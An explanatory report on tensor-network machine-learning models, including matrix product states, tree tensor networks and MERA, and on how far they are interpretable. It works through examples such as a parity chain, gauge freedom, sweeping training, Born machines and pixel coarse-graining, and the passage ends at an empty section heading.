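# Tensor networks and MERA as interpretable machine-learning architectures

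## What is a tensor network, and why might a model built from one be easier to interpret?

A tensor network represents one very large array of numbers as many small arrays that share indices. Physicists developed tensor networks in the 1990s to describe quantum systems of many particles, where the number of quantities to track grows exponentially with the number of particles. Numerical analysts arrived at some of the same constructions independently, so several have two names. Since 2016, researchers have also trained tensor networks as machine-learning models, for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

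Tensor networks are attractive partly because they compress and partly because they are mathematically simple. An ordinary neural network alternates matrix multiplications with nonlinear functions, which make it hard to prove or calculate much about the network. A tensor-network model applies one fixed function to each input and after that only multiplies and adds. People who work on these models often call them interpretable, and they use the word for two separate claims: that one can compute facts about the model exactly from its weights, and that one can say what its parts represent. The evidence for the two claims is very different.

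### Tensors, contraction and diagrams

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. A colour image has three, for row, column and colour channel. Contraction joins two tensors: take an index that both of them have, multiply the matching entries, and sum over that index. The matrix product is the familiar case:

C(i,k) = Σⱼ A(i,j) · B(j,k)

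The shared index j disappears, and i and k remain. The same rule applies to tensors with more indices. If A has indices i, j and m, and B has indices m, k and l, contracting over m gives a tensor with the four indices i, j, k and l. If every index takes ten values, two tensors of 1,000 entries become one tensor of 10,000. Contraction leaves fewer tensors in the network but can greatly increase the number of entries, and the order of the contractions often determines whether a calculation is quick or infeasible. *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the field, notes that finding the best order for an arbitrary network is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known.

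Formulas with dozens of indices are hard to read, so researchers draw them as diagrams, using a notation that Roger Penrose published in 1971. Each tensor is a shape with one line for each index, and joining two lines means summing over the index they share. The matrix product is drawn as two circles side by side, with one line between them and one loose line at each end. A diagram with two loose lines represents a matrix, a diagram with one represents a vector, and a diagram with none represents a single number.

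### From an image to a polynomial

Take a model with N inputs, say the N pixels of a grey-scale image, each a number between 0 and 1. The feature map is the fixed function that turns each input into a short vector of d numbers before the network acts. The simplest choice is φ(x) = (1, x), which makes d = 2. The feature map for the whole image, Φ(x), then takes one entry from each of these short vectors and multiplies them together, in every possible combination. With three inputs there are eight combinations, and the model gives each one a weight. Novikov, Trofimov and Oseledets (2016), in *Exponential Machines*, write out the result in full:

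f(x) = W₀₀₀ + W₁₀₀x₁ + W₀₁₀x₂ + W₀₀₁x₃ + W₁₁₀x₁x₂ + W₁₀₁x₁x₃ + W₀₁₁x₂x₃ + W₁₁₁x₁x₂x₃

In short form, this is f(x) = W·Φ(x), where the tensor W holds all the weights. A classifier has one such function for each label and predicts the label whose function gives the largest output.

The products matter because some information exists only in combinations. Novikov and colleagues give the example of judging whether a review is positive. Neither "like" nor "not" is enough to tell on its own, but together they strongly suggest that the review is negative.

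The function f is a weighted sum of the entries of Φ(x), so it is linear in Φ(x). As a function of the pixels, it is a polynomial whose longest term multiplies all N of them together. No pixel appears squared, so with all other pixels fixed, f is a straight line in the remaining one. Other feature maps change this shape. Stoudenmire and Schwab (2016), in *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks*, used the pair cos(πx/2) and sin(πx/2), which makes the dependence on a single pixel a mixture of a cosine and a sine.

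The feature map is therefore the only nonlinear part of the model, and it is fixed and known before training. Stoudenmire (2018), in *Learning Relevant Features of Data with Multi-scale Tensor Networks*, says tensor networks are "amenable to theoretical analysis" because everything else is linear. Linear models are also the standard example of an interpretable model because a reader can see from each weight what its feature contributes, but here there are too many weights to read or even store.

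### Counting the weights

The weight tensor W has one entry for each combination of feature-map entries, so N inputs with d values each give dᴺ entries. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With d = 2, W has 2⁷⁸⁴ entries, or roughly 10²³⁶.

A tensor network gets round this by never forming W. The simplest arrangement is a chain with one small tensor for each input. Physicists call it a matrix product state (MPS) and mathematicians call it a tensor train. For four inputs it reads

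W(s₁,s₂,s₃,s₄) = Σ A₁(s₁,α) · A₂(α,s₂,β) · A₃(β,s₃,γ) · A₄(γ,s₄)

where the sum runs over α, β and γ. The indices s₁ to s₄ are the loose lines, one for each input. The indices α, β and γ are the bonds, which link neighbouring tensors. The number of values a bond can take is the bond dimension, χ. A tensor in the middle of the chain has d·χ² entries, so the whole chain has about N·d·χ². For 784 pixels, d = 2 and χ = 100, that comes to 784 × 2 × 10,000 = 15,680,000 numbers. With χ = 10 it would be 156,800.

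Evaluating the model also takes little computation. We start at one end and contract the first pixel's short vector with the first tensor, which gives a vector of χ numbers. Each further pixel supplies a χ × χ matrix that multiplies this vector, until the last tensor turns it into a single number. Novikov and colleagues prove that the number of operations grows only as N·χ². Some tens of millions of multiplications are enough to compute a sum of 10²³⁶ terms exactly, up to rounding.

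A chain can represent any tensor if its bonds can grow without limit, but for an arbitrary tensor over 784 pixels, the middle bond would need 2³⁹² values. Capping the bond dimension at 100 restricts the model to weight tensors that require very little information to pass between the left and right parts of the chain. Training adjusts the small tensors directly, so the model always stays within this restricted set. Whether the restriction suits real data has to be tested, because the parameter count doesn't determine it.

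Fifteen million numbers is tiny compared with 10²³⁶, but still far more than anyone can read. Ran and Su (2023), in *Tensor network for interpretable and efficient quantum-inspired machine learning*, estimate that a chain that generates MNIST digits accurately has about 10⁸ parameters.

### What a bond carries

Physicists usually measure how strongly a bond connects the two sides of the chain by cutting the chain at that bond and treating W as a matrix, with all the indices on the left combined into one row index and all those on the right into one column index. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of terms, each a pattern on the left multiplied by a pattern on the right and by a non-negative number, the singular value. If the bond has dimension χ, at most χ of the singular values are nonzero. Many algorithms shrink a bond by keeping only the terms with the largest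 singular values, which gives the best approximation of the matrix with that number of terms.

To get a single number, square the singular values and divide by their total, so that they add up to one like probabilities. Call the results p. The entanglement entropy of the cut is

S = −Σ p ln p

The name comes from quantum mechanics, but the quantity can be computed for any array of numbers. The entropy S is zero when W has only one nonzero singular value, in which case W is the product of a factor for the left side and a factor for the right. S reaches its maximum, ln χ, when all χ singular values are equal. A bond of dimension 100 can therefore carry an entropy of at most 4.6, whereas the middle cut of an unrestricted tensor over 784 pixels could reach 392 × ln 2, or about 272.

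Two-input models make it easier to see what the entropy measures. With φ(x) = (1, x) the weight tensor is a 2 × 2 matrix, and a few simple functions give these values:

| f(x₁, x₂) | Singular values of W | Entropy S |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1, 0 | 0 |
| (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) | 2, 0 | 0 |
| 1 + x₁x₂ | 1, 1 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1, 1 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The entropy S measures how far the weights W are from a single product. The pure interaction x₁x₂ therefore has zero entropy, while the plain sum x₁ + x₂, whose inputs do not interact in the everyday sense, has the maximum possible for two inputs. The entropy also depends on the feature map. Replacing φ(x) = (1, x) with (1, x − ½) lowers the entropy of x₁ + x₂ from 0.69 to 0.38, even though the function is unchanged. S is an exact property of W, but interpreting it as "how strongly these pixels depend on each other" requires further analysis.

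In physics, the entropy explains why tensor networks work. In many systems of interest, the entropy between a region and its surroundings follows an area law, meaning that it grows with the size of the region's boundary rather than its volume. Ran and Su illustrate this with villages whose inhabitants can talk only to people close by, so the amount of talk between one village and the rest of the country depends on the length of the village's border. A stretch of a chain has only two end points as its border, however long it is, so a fixed bond dimension is enough.

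### Coarse-graining

Some tensor networks also have layers, which are based on coarse-graining, or replacing a detailed description with a smaller one that keeps chosen large-scale properties. Shrinking an image is a simple example. To save training time, Stoudenmire and Schwab reduced the MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 14 × 14 pixels by averaging clusters of four pixels. A block with the values 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 becomes a single pixel of 0.2. The four values can be rewritten as one average and three differences, and this procedure keeps the average and discards the differences. Repeating it gives a 7 × 7 image in which each pixel represents a 4 × 4 patch of the original.

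In physics, the renormalization group is a procedure that repeatedly removes the finest remaining detail from the description of a system. In a magnet or a fluid, this can show which features of the microscopic description still matter at large distances.

Averaging four pixels gives the same result for a black-and-white checkerboard as for a uniform grey patch. If the difference matters, we should keep a different combination of the pixels. A layered tensor network can learn from the data which combinations to keep, using tensors called isometries, which rotate several indices together and keep only some of the resulting directions.

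Three arrangements of tensors are common. A matrix product state is a line of tensors, one for each input, each bonded to its neighbours. A tree tensor network merges groups of inputs layer by layer, ending in a single top tensor. The multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz (MERA) is a tree with extra tensors, called disentanglers, between neighbouring branches. These remove short-range dependence across block boundaries before each merging step.

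### Tractable and readable

This report distinguishes two kinds of interpretability, tractability and readability. A quantity is tractable if it can be computed exactly from the weights in time polynomial in the size of the model. A component is readable if a person can say what it represents and that description passes a test. For example, if one value of a bond is said to record whether the left half of a digit contains a closed loop, then opening the loop should change that value, and moving the same strokes without opening the loop should not.

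There is a strong case that tensor networks are tractable. Ran and Su describe models that treat the square of the network's output as a probability. One can then calculate the probability distribution of a single pixel, either with all the others summed out or given their values. Done naively, the first calculation involves every one of those 10²³⁶ coefficients, but the chain does it in polynomial time. Individual predictions can also be explained with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by their contribution. Computing these exactly is NP-hard for neural networks in general, but *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Valverde et al., 2025) reports that it is feasible for tensor networks and very fast for chains. Tractability does depend on the network's shape, since chains and trees can be contracted efficiently but two-dimensional grids of tensors generally require approximation.

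A tree tensor network may also be easier to interpret because each layer has a known scale. If every merging step joins two branches, a tensor in the third layer depends on a block of exactly eight inputs, and one knows which eight before training starts. This is an advantage over a fully connected network, although the units of a convolutional network also depend on known patches of the image. Knowing which inputs a tensor depends on does not reveal what it computes from them. Stoudenmire, who trained such trees on images, suggested that the simple form of an isometry could help people analyse a trained model, and left the question of whether the layers learn a hierarchy of features to future work.

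Stoudenmire and Schwab argue that the bonds of a trained chain pick out a relatively small set of important features, and that the structure can help determine "which features the model actually uses". This is right in a mathematical sense, because when the tensors are in a suitable form, the values of a bond label only χ directions in feature space. But each direction is a weighted sum of an enormous number of products of pixels, and nothing in the construction ensures that such a sum corresponds to a stroke, a loop or anything else a person has a word for.

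There is a further obstacle, called gauge freedom. One can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse into a bond, absorb one into the tensor on the left and the other into the tensor on the right, and the model computes the same function from different numbers. Take x₁ + x₂ again. One way of splitting it across the bond is x₁·1 + 1·x₂, and it is tempting to read this as one value of the bond carrying the first input and the other leaving room for the second. Another way is

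½(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) + ½(1 − x₁)(x₂ − 1)

which multiplies out to the same thing and invites no such reading. The usual remedy is to let the singular value decomposition choose the basis. Here it cannot choose, because the two singular values are equal and both splittings are valid decompositions. In a trained model exact ties are unlikely, so the decomposition usually does single out one basis, up to signs. It is the basis that orders the directions by the size of their singular values, and there's no general reason why those should be the directions that mean something to a person.

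Valverde and colleagues count gauge freedom as an advantage for privacy because scrambling the internal tensors makes it harder to extract information about the training data from them. They say this also makes the internal structure harder to interpret, yet they list interpretability among the strengths of the same models. These positions are compatible if interpretability means being able to efficiently compute quantities such as entropies and probabilities, which don't depend on the gauge, but they are hard to reconcile if it means being able to understand the model by inspecting its individual tensors.

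Much of the literature presents tensor networks as interpretable by design. Ran and Su class them as "white-box" models, which people can understand from the way they work, in contrast to models that need a post hoc explanation, constructed after training, that may depend heavily on the data or on details of the model. That seems fair for tractable quantities, because the design guarantees that they can be calculated. The contrast is much weaker for readability. The design fixes the shape of the network, but training sets the numbers, and somebody still has to work out what they stand for, as with a neural network, although the tools for doing so are better. Ran and Su say that a systematic framework of interpretability still needs significantly more effort.

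The guarantees also apply only to models that are tensor networks from end to end. Compressing an existing neural network's weight matrices into chains of tensors leaves its nonlinear functions in place, and Valverde and colleagues warn that the literature often overlooks the difference between the two kinds of model. Interpretability research with tensors has barely begun for language models. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensors and describes their contribution to it as "not efficiency but description", a way to write down what a model computes so that its structure is visible.

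Valverde and colleagues conclude that tensor networks offer provable advantages in interpretability, but they also observe that the field has no standard metrics for measuring it. Proving that a model is readable would require an agreed measure of readability, so the proofs are presumably about tractability.

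## How does a matrix product state learn from data?

The sums over the bonds of a matrix product state are matrix multiplications, so for N inputs that are each 0 or 1 the chain formula becomes

W(s₁,…,s_N) = l · A₁(s₁) · A₂(s₂) ⋯ A_N(s_N) · r

Each binary input selects one of the two matrices at its position, and multiplying the product of the selected matrices by the row vector l on the left and the column vector r on the right gives a single number. For a grey pixel of value x, the cosine and sine feature map uses a mixture of the two matrices, cos(πx/2)·A(0) + sin(πx/2)·A(1).

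Training has to find matrices that make the output useful. To see how, it helps to start with a chain small enough to write down by hand.

### A chain that computes parity

The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of ones. We want a chain that outputs 1 for odd strings and 0 for even ones. A bond dimension of 2 is enough, with the same two matrices at every position (the semicolon separates rows):

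A(0) = [1 0; 0 1],  A(1) = [0 1; 1 0],  l = (1, 0),  r = (0, 1)

A(0) is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and A(1) swaps the two entries of a vector. For the string 1, 0, 1, the calculation starts from (1, 0). The first bit swaps the entries, giving (0, 1). The second bit changes nothing, and the third swaps the entries back to (1, 0). Multiplying by r picks out the second entry, which is 0, the correct output for a string with an even number of 1s.

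At each point along the chain, the vector is (1, 0) if the number of ones so far is even and (0, 1) if it is odd. The internal index therefore carries the running parity. We can confirm this by flipping one bit, which changes the vector at every later position.

The chain is also a compact way to write a complicated polynomial. With the feature map φ(x) = (1, x), the parity of N bits is ½ − ½(1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)⋯(1 − 2x_N), which expands to 2ᴺ − 1 terms, all with nonzero weights. For 20 bits that is more than a million terms, but the chain represents the polynomial with twelve numbers for any N.

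### The same function in another basis

The reading above depends on the basis of the bond, which gauge freedom lets us change. With an invertible matrix G, each A(s) becomes G⁻¹·A(s)·G, and the end vectors become l·G and G⁻¹·r. A natural choice is the Hadamard matrix, G = [1 1; 1 −1]/√2, which is its own inverse. The parity chain becomes

A(0) = [1 0; 0 1],  A(1) = [1 0; 0 −1],  l = (1, 1)/√2,  r = (1, −1)/√2

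Both matrices are now diagonal, so the two values of the index never mix. These are the vectors for the string 1, 0, 1 in the two bases:

| Bits read so far | Original basis | Hadamard basis |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) | (1, 1)/√2 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (1, −1)/√2 |
| 1, 0 | (0, 1) | (1, −1)/√2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1)/√2 |
| Output | 0 | 0 |

In the Hadamard basis, the first value of the index carries a constant and the second carries a sign that flips with every 1, so neither stands for "odd so far". Parity can still be recovered from the whole vector, and in this basis it can be read as a constant minus a product of signs. Most bases have no such simple interpretation. For example, rotating the original basis by 15 degrees turns A(1) into [0.50 0.87; 0.87 −0.50], which few people would recognise as parity.

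Perez-Garcia, Verstraete and colleagues prove in *Matrix Product State Representations* that matrix multiplications on the bonds are the only freedom in choosing a chain with two open ends for a given tensor, because any such chain can be brought to one standard form this way. The matrices need not be square, since a chain may have larger bonds than it needs. The ambiguity is therefore well understood, and one can try to remove it by agreeing on a standard basis.

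### Canonical form

The standard form is called canonical form, and a computer can reach it in one pass from each end. Starting from the left, it writes the first tensor as a matrix, with the left bond and the input together as the row index and the right bond as the column index. It then takes the singular value decomposition, U·S·V, keeps U as the new tensor, multiplies S·V into the next tensor to the right, and repeats. Each new tensor satisfies UᵀU = I, so its columns, one for each value of the right bond, are perpendicular unit vectors. Doing the same from the right end leaves one χ × χ matrix where the two passes meet.

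*The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states* (2010), a standard review of the physics methods, explains that the singular values of that small matrix are exactly those of the whole weight tensor W at that cut. With a bond dimension of 100, the matrix is only 100 × 100 however long the chain is, so the entropies of a trained chain can be computed in practice.

Canonical form then uses the singular directions, ordered by the size of their singular values, as the basis of each bond. Perez-Garcia and colleagues show that this determines the basis unless some singular values are equal. *Geometry of Matrix Product States* (2012) points out that the signs of the directions, or their phases if the numbers are complex, can still vary.

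At every cut, the parity chain's two singular values both equal 2^(N/2 − 1), so canonical form allows the original basis, the Hadamard basis and every rotation in between. A slight imperfection breaks this tie, but the resulting basis depends on the imperfection. If 0.01 is added to every output, the singular values become 0.51 and 0.50 times 2^(N/2). The leading direction is then the constant, and canonical form selects the Hadamard basis. If the chain instead outputs 0 for a few of the odd strings, beginnings with an even number of ones still pair only with odd endings, and odd beginnings only with even ones. Each singular direction therefore involves beginnings of a single parity, and canonical form selects the original basis. *Modeling Sequences with Quantum States* (2019) analyses a chain built from a sample of even-parity strings in which one tensor sorts beginnings by parity.

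Using a standard form also limits what someone can learn by inspecting a trained chain. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) relies on the fact that one can choose a standard set of tensors that reveals only the model's input-output behaviour. This removes any traces of training left in the original tensors. An inspector can then study the function without those traces, but can't tell from the tensors how the model came to compute it.

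### Training by sweeping

Stoudenmire and Schwab adapted their training method from the density matrix renormalization group, an algorithm physicists use to find the lowest-energy states of chains of particles. The method improves two neighbouring tensors at a time while the rest of the chain stays fixed. The model has one output for each of the ten digits, and one of the two tensors has an extra index for the digit. The target is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

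1. Merge the two tensors by contracting the bond between them. With a bond dimension of 120 the merged tensor has 120 × 2 × 2 × 120 = 57,600 entries for each digit.
2. Pass every training image through the fixed parts of the chain to the left and right. Each image shrinks to an array of the same 57,600 entries, and the model's output is a plain weighted sum of them.
3. Take a gradient step. The change to the merged tensor is a sum over the training images, with each image's array multiplied by the error the model made on it.
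4. Split the merged tensor in two again with a singular value decomposition, moving the digit index along to the next tensor.
5. Truncate. The split can produce up to 240 singular values, and the algorithm keeps only the largest, either a fixed number of them or all those above a threshold.

The algorithm then moves to the next bond and sweeps back when it reaches the end of the chain. Because the output is linear in the merged tensor, each step is an ordinary least-squares problem with no false local minima, although the full training problem may have them. The computing time for a sweep grows linearly with the number of pixels and with the number of training images, and as the cube of the bond dimension.

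In canonical form, all the other tensors have perpendicular directions, so dropping the smallest singular values of the merged tensor gives the best approximation to the entire weight tensor, as measured by the squared difference between the weights. This can still drop a direction that matters for telling a 4 from a 9 if its singular value is small. Dropping every singular value below a threshold also sets the size of each bond automatically, so the chain becomes wide only where the data require it.

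Stoudenmire and Schwab shrank each MNIST image to 196 pixels and ordered the pixels along a zigzag path. A bond dimension of 10 gave an error of about 5 per cent on both the training and the test images, and 20 reduced it to 2 per cent. With 120, the largest they tried, the model misclassified 97 of the 10,000 test images (0.97 per cent) after three sweeps. This model has up to about 5.6 million parameters, compared with about 39,000 for a bond dimension of 10. It made only 32 mistakes on the training images, and they were surprised that it generalised so well with no constraint except the bond dimension.

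The feature map also affects how flexible the model is. In a toy problem with two inputs, Stoudenmire and Schwab drew 100 points from each of two overlapping distributions and trained a model to separate the two groups. When the feature map turned each input into two components, the learned boundary was close to the best possible one. With three components the model began to overfit, and with six the boundary mostly reflected random variation in the sample.

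Each step of a sweep uses all the training images, which takes much more computation than the small random batches neural networks usually learn from. When Stoudenmire and Schwab combined batches with sweeping, they could not match the accuracy of the full calculation. That may be one reason large tests are rare. According to Valverde and colleagues, most evaluations still use small datasets such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, so the practical potential of supervised tensor networks remains unclear.

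### A parallel origin

*Exponential Machines* appeared in May 2016, the same month as the Stoudenmire and Schwab model, which Novikov and colleagues describe as concurrent work. They came from numerical mathematics and wanted to model interactions between features, such as those of users and films in a recommender system. Their model is the same kind of chain, with the feature map (1, x), but they train it differently. All tensors with a given bond dimension form a curved surface inside the space of all weight tensors. Their method projects the gradient onto directions along this surface, takes a step, and then rounds the result back to the allowed bond dimension. This works with small batches but requires fixing the bond dimension in advance.

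They also found that the starting point matters a great deal. On a dataset with 160 features, training from random tensors made no progress, perhaps partly because a product of 160 random factors tends to vanish or explode. They instead started from a linear model, which a chain of bond dimension 2 can represent exactly. If each input contributes the matrix [1 wₖxₖ; 0 1], then a vector that starts as (1, 0) becomes (1, w₁x₁), then (1, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and so on. The bond carries a running sum, much as the bond of the parity chain carries a running parity. Training then adds interactions to this working linear model.

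### Chains that model probabilities

A classifier needs labels. Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Generative Modeling Using Matrix Product States*, trained chains on unlabelled data to learn which images are likely. The output of a chain can be negative, so it cannot serve as a probability directly. They squared it:

p(x) = |Ψ(x)|² / Z

Ψ(x) is the chain's output for the string x, and Z is the sum of |Ψ(x)|² over all possible strings. Dividing |Ψ(x)|² by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Quantum mechanics obtains probabilities in the same way, by Born's rule, so these models are called Born machines.

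For most models that assign an unnormalised score to every input, Z is the obstacle. A Boltzmann machine, an earlier neural network of this type, has to estimate it by random sampling. In a chain the sum splits up. Write |Ψ(x)|² as two copies of the chain side by side. The first pixel affects only the first matrix in each copy, so one can sum over its two values before touching the second pixel. The calculation carries a χ × χ matrix L along the chain and updates it at each position (for real numbers) by

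L → A(0)ᵀ·L·A(0) + A(1)ᵀ·L·A(1)

For the parity chain, L starts as [1 0; 0 0] and becomes the identity after one bit. Each further bit doubles it, so after N bits, applying the end vector gives Z = 2ᴺ⁻¹. This is correct because half of all N-bit strings are odd. The calculation takes N steps instead of 2ᴺ. For 784 pixels and a bond dimension of 100, the same calculation takes about three billion multiplications, which a computer does in seconds.

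The same calculation gives marginal probabilities. To find the probability that certain pixels have certain values, we use only the matching term in the update at those pixels and sum over both values at the rest. Dividing one marginal by another gives a conditional probability, such as the probability that a pixel is black given the left half of the image. These probabilities are all exact up to rounding. For grey pixels, an integral replaces each sum, and *A Matrix Product State Model for Simultaneous Classification and Generation* (2024) uses this to train one chain that both classifies inputs and generates new ones. The formulas are simplest if the components of the feature map are orthonormal functions, which Stoudenmire and Schwab's cosine and sine are not.

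Sampling is also direct. Han and colleagues start at the last pixel, compute the probability that it is black, and draw its value with that probability. They then compute the probability for the next pixel given that value, and continue until the image is complete. In canonical form, summing over the pixels not yet drawn gives the identity matrix, so each probability is the squared length of a vector. For the three-bit parity chain, the first two bits are each 0 or 1 with probability ½ and the last is whichever value makes the total odd, so each of the four odd strings has probability ¼. Every sample is independent of the previous one, whereas a Boltzmann machine moves from one sample to the next by changing a few bits at a time and can get stuck.

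Parity is hard for other generative models to learn. *Probabilistic Modeling with Matrix Product States* (2019) notes that researchers had difficulty training restricted Boltzmann machines on it, even with every valid string in the training set. Any incomplete string has as many valid completions as invalid ones, so a model that learns from fragments gets no signal. A chain's success on parity is limited evidence of how well chains suit photographs or text.

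Han and colleagues trained the chain by sweeping, as in the supervised case, but minimised a different loss, the average of −ln p over the training images. Because Z can be computed exactly, so can the loss and its gradient. Their first test used a set of thirty 4 × 4 images made of bars or stripes. The loss fell to within 10⁻¹⁰ of its theoretical minimum, ln 30, and a million samples contained none of the other 65,506 possible images, so the chain had memorised the set. In a test with random patterns, a chain of bond dimension χ could memorise up to χ of them. This makes sense because a sum of χ single-pattern tensors fits into such a chain.

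Handwritten digits were harder to learn. With 1,000 training images and a bond dimension of up to 800, the loss reached 16.8, compared with ln 1000, or about 6.9, for perfect memorisation. The samples had blank margins and plausible pen strokes, but many were not recognisable as digits. The chain did much better at filling in missing parts. When Han and colleagues removed 12 columns from the left or right of a training image, the reconstruction was almost identical to the original. When they removed rows from the top or bottom, the chain sometimes produced a different digit, such as turning a 1 into a 7.

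That difference reflects the shape of the chain. Han and colleagues laid the image out row by row, so a pixel and the one directly below it are 28 steps apart. The bonds at the blank left and right edges of the image were large because all the information linking one row to the next passes through them. A chain also tends to lose correlations over long distances, which matters for images and text in general. Han and colleagues suggest that classification can use much smaller bonds because local features are often enough to identify a digit, whereas generating one requires distant pixels to be consistent with each other.

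On images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, a chain trained on 1,000 examples also overfit. Its loss on unseen images reached about 40.3, then rose rapidly as training continued. With 60,000 examples, the loss on unseen images was still falling when training stopped.

Tensor networks can also model the conditional probabilities used in sampling directly, instead of deriving them from a joint distribution. *Tensor networks for unsupervised machine learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) models the probability of each variable given the earlier ones, as language models do when they generate text. Multiplying these probabilities gives a normalised distribution without computing Z. In general, though, such a model gives conditionals in only one fixed order and no longer offers an efficient way to sum out an arbitrary set of pixels.

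### Hidden Markov models

Statisticians had for decades used a close relative of these chains, the hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence through a hidden state that takes one of r values. At each step the state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current value, and the new state determines the probabilities of the observed symbol. Summing over all possible paths of the hidden state gives the probability of an observed sequence.

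That sum is a tensor contraction. Let the entry of A(x) in row j and column k be the probability of moving from state j to state k, times the probability that state k produces the symbol x. The product of these matrices gives the probability of the sequence, without squaring. In *Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling*, Glasser, Sweke and colleagues (2019) use this to show that every hidden Markov model is a matrix product state with no negative entries, whose bond dimension is the number of hidden states. They also prove that, conversely, any matrix product state with no negative entries and bond dimension r is equivalent to a hidden Markov model with at most r² or d·r hidden states, whichever is smaller.

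The parity chain in its original basis has no negative entries, so it corresponds to a hidden Markov model that generates odd strings. With r = 2 and d = 2, the model needs at most four hidden states, one for each combination of running parity and latest bit. In the Hadamard basis the chain contains a −1, and its bond index would not be read as a hidden state. Requiring non-negative entries rules out most changes of basis and gives each bond value a probabilistic meaning, as a state the system may be in. It doesn't determine what that state represents in the data, so people still have to work that out from the trained model, as they would with any other.

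The bonds of a Born machine don't have this interpretation, because its terms can be negative and cancel each other. Whether it needs a smaller bond dimension than a non-negative chain depends on the distribution. Glasser and colleagues construct distributions over 2N bits that a Born machine with real numbers represents with bond dimension 2, while a non-negative chain needs at least N. They also construct distributions for which the non-negative chain needs only 2, while the real Born machine needs at least the number of primes up to 2ᴺ⁺¹, which is 309 for 20 bits. Using complex numbers in a Born machine instead of real ones can sometimes reduce the required bond dimension by an arbitrarily large factor.

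Glasser and colleagues therefore recommend a third model, the locally purified state, which gives each tensor an additional hidden index and sums over it after squaring. It can represent any distribution with a bond dimension no larger than a non-negative chain or a Born machine would need. They compared the models on six real datasets, including family histories, congressional votes and medical records. At equal bond dimension, Born machines and locally purified states fitted the data considerably better than non-negative chains, which performed about as well as hidden Markov models trained in the usual way. The main comparison measured the fit to the training data, without regularisation, so it is evidence of what the models can express rather than how well they predict new cases.

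## How does a tree tensor network coarse-grain an image?

A tree tensor network coarse-grains an image by merging pixels in pairs, then merging the pairs, and continuing until two large blocks meet in a single top tensor. With 1,024 pixels, the path between any two of them passes through at most 19 tensors. In a matrix product state, the path can pass through all 1,024, because the tensors form a chain and information must cross every bond between the two pixels.

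Merging pixels has to discard some information because the full feature vector grows exponentially with the number of pixels. If each pixel has a vector with two entries, a block of four pixels needs 16 entries, and a block of 32 needs more than four billion. The algorithm Stoudenmire published in 2018 uses the training images to choose which combinations to keep.

### Merging two pixels

The feature map φ(x) = (1, x) turns two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, into the vectors (1, x₁) and (1, x₂). Multiplying each entry of the first vector by each entry of the second gives the vector v = (1, x₂, x₁, x₁x₂).

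1. Compute the covariance matrix ρ₁₂, the average of v·vᵀ over the training images. Here it is a 4 × 4 matrix. (The usual definition of covariance subtracts the mean first, but this one does not.)
2. Diagonalize it. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of v, and each eigenvalue is the average squared length of the data along its direction.
3. Keep the D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
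4. Replace v by Uᵀv in every training image, so that a vector with D entries now describes the pair.
5. Do the same for every other pair of pixels. Then treat the new vectors as if they were pixels, and repeat.

If the number of pixels N is a power of two, log₂N rounds reduce the image to one vector. For a classifier, Stoudenmire stops when two vectors are left and uses the top tensor to merge them.

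The matrix U is an isometry, which means that it satisfies

Σ U(s₁,s₂,t) · U(s₁,s₂,t′) = 1 if t = t′, and 0 otherwise

where the sum runs over s₁ and s₂, the indices of the two pixels. In matrix form this is UᵀU = I. Applying Uᵀ preserves all lengths and angles within the directions it keeps and deletes everything perpendicular to them. The condition does not limit what a tree can compute. As Chen and Barthel point out in *Machine learning with tree tensor networks, CP rank constraints, and tensor dropout* (2023), gauge freedom allows one to turn the tensors of any tree into isometries.

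To choose D, Stoudenmire sets a cutoff ε and keeps enough directions to bring the truncation error below it:

E = (sum of the discarded eigenvalues) / (sum of all the eigenvalues)

As with a chain, the cutoff lets each bond dimension adapt to the data.

For a small example, suppose that both pixels are 0 in half of the training images and both are 1 in the other half. Then v is either (1, 0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1, 1), and

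ρ₁₂ = ½ · [2 1 1 1; 1 1 1 1; 1 1 1 1; 1 1 1 1]

The eigenvalues are about 2.151, 0.349, 0 and 0, which add up to 2.5. Keeping two directions loses nothing. Keeping only one gives a truncation error of 0.349/2.5, or 13.9 per cent. The two leading eigenvectors produce the features

t₁ = 0.601 + 0.461(x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)

t₂ = 0.799 − 0.347(x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)

Both features depend on the pixels only through x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which is 0 for the dark pair and 3 for the bright one. A rotation turns them into an equivalent pair, the constant 1 and (x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/√3. This pair is much easier to interpret because its only varying feature measures brightness, but ordering the directions by eigenvalue does not select it.

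Keeping two directions is lossless only for images like those in the training set. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both become roughly (1.06, 0.45), so later layers cannot distinguish them. If the training set had contained only those two pairs, in equal numbers, the eigenvalues would have been 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the second feature would have been (x₂ − x₁)/√2. The isometry would have kept the contrast between the pixels, which averaging would remove.

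In a larger image, ρ₁₂ also depends on the remaining pixels. Stoudenmire obtains it from the covariance matrix of the whole image by summing out all the other indices, which multiplies each image's contribution by the squared lengths of its other feature vectors. These lengths all start at 1 with the cosine and sine feature map. With (1, x), the squared length is 1 for a pixel of value 0 and 2 for a pixel of value 1, so an image with ten more pixels of value 1 than another counts about a thousand times as much, unless one normalises the vectors first.

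### The link to kernel principal component analysis

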